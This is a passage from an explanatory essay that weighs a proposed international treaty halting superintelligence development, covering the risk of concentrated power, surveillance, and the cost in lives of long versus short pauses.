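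Scher and colleagues reply that the present path is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear plants, restricts nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance, and that narrow legal powers and openness could limit abuse.

This is a strong reply if superintelligence is only a few years away. If it is impossible or very distant, the world would have accepted the surveillance for much less benefit. Governments could also keep using today's models to watch their citizens, since the halt would leave those models running. The treaty would be easier to defend if more countries sat on the council and inspectors had to publish their reasons for refusing a training run.

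### What would people lose?

A halt would leave today's tools in use, and the draft treaty would let researchers keep developing specialised systems for work such as drug discovery and climate modelling. People would lose any benefits that only a more capable general model could have provided.

That loss grows with time, so a halt of decades is much harder to justify than a short pause. To save lives on average, a 20-year halt would have to reduce the chance of human extinction ten times as much as a two-year pause. The 20-year halt would have to reduce it by more than 0.25 percentage points if stronger AI would prevent 1 million deaths a year, and by more than 7.5 points if it would prevent 30 million. Scher and colleagues repeatedly use 10% as an example of a risk that no government should accept. If stronger AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, a 20-year halt would have to remove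 more than three-quarters of a 10% risk to save lives on average.

This calculation assumes that the medical benefits would start at once. It supports an agreement that governments can renew every few years, as they learn how dangerous AI is and how much safety research has achieved. But each renewal would also give an impatient government a chance to leave.
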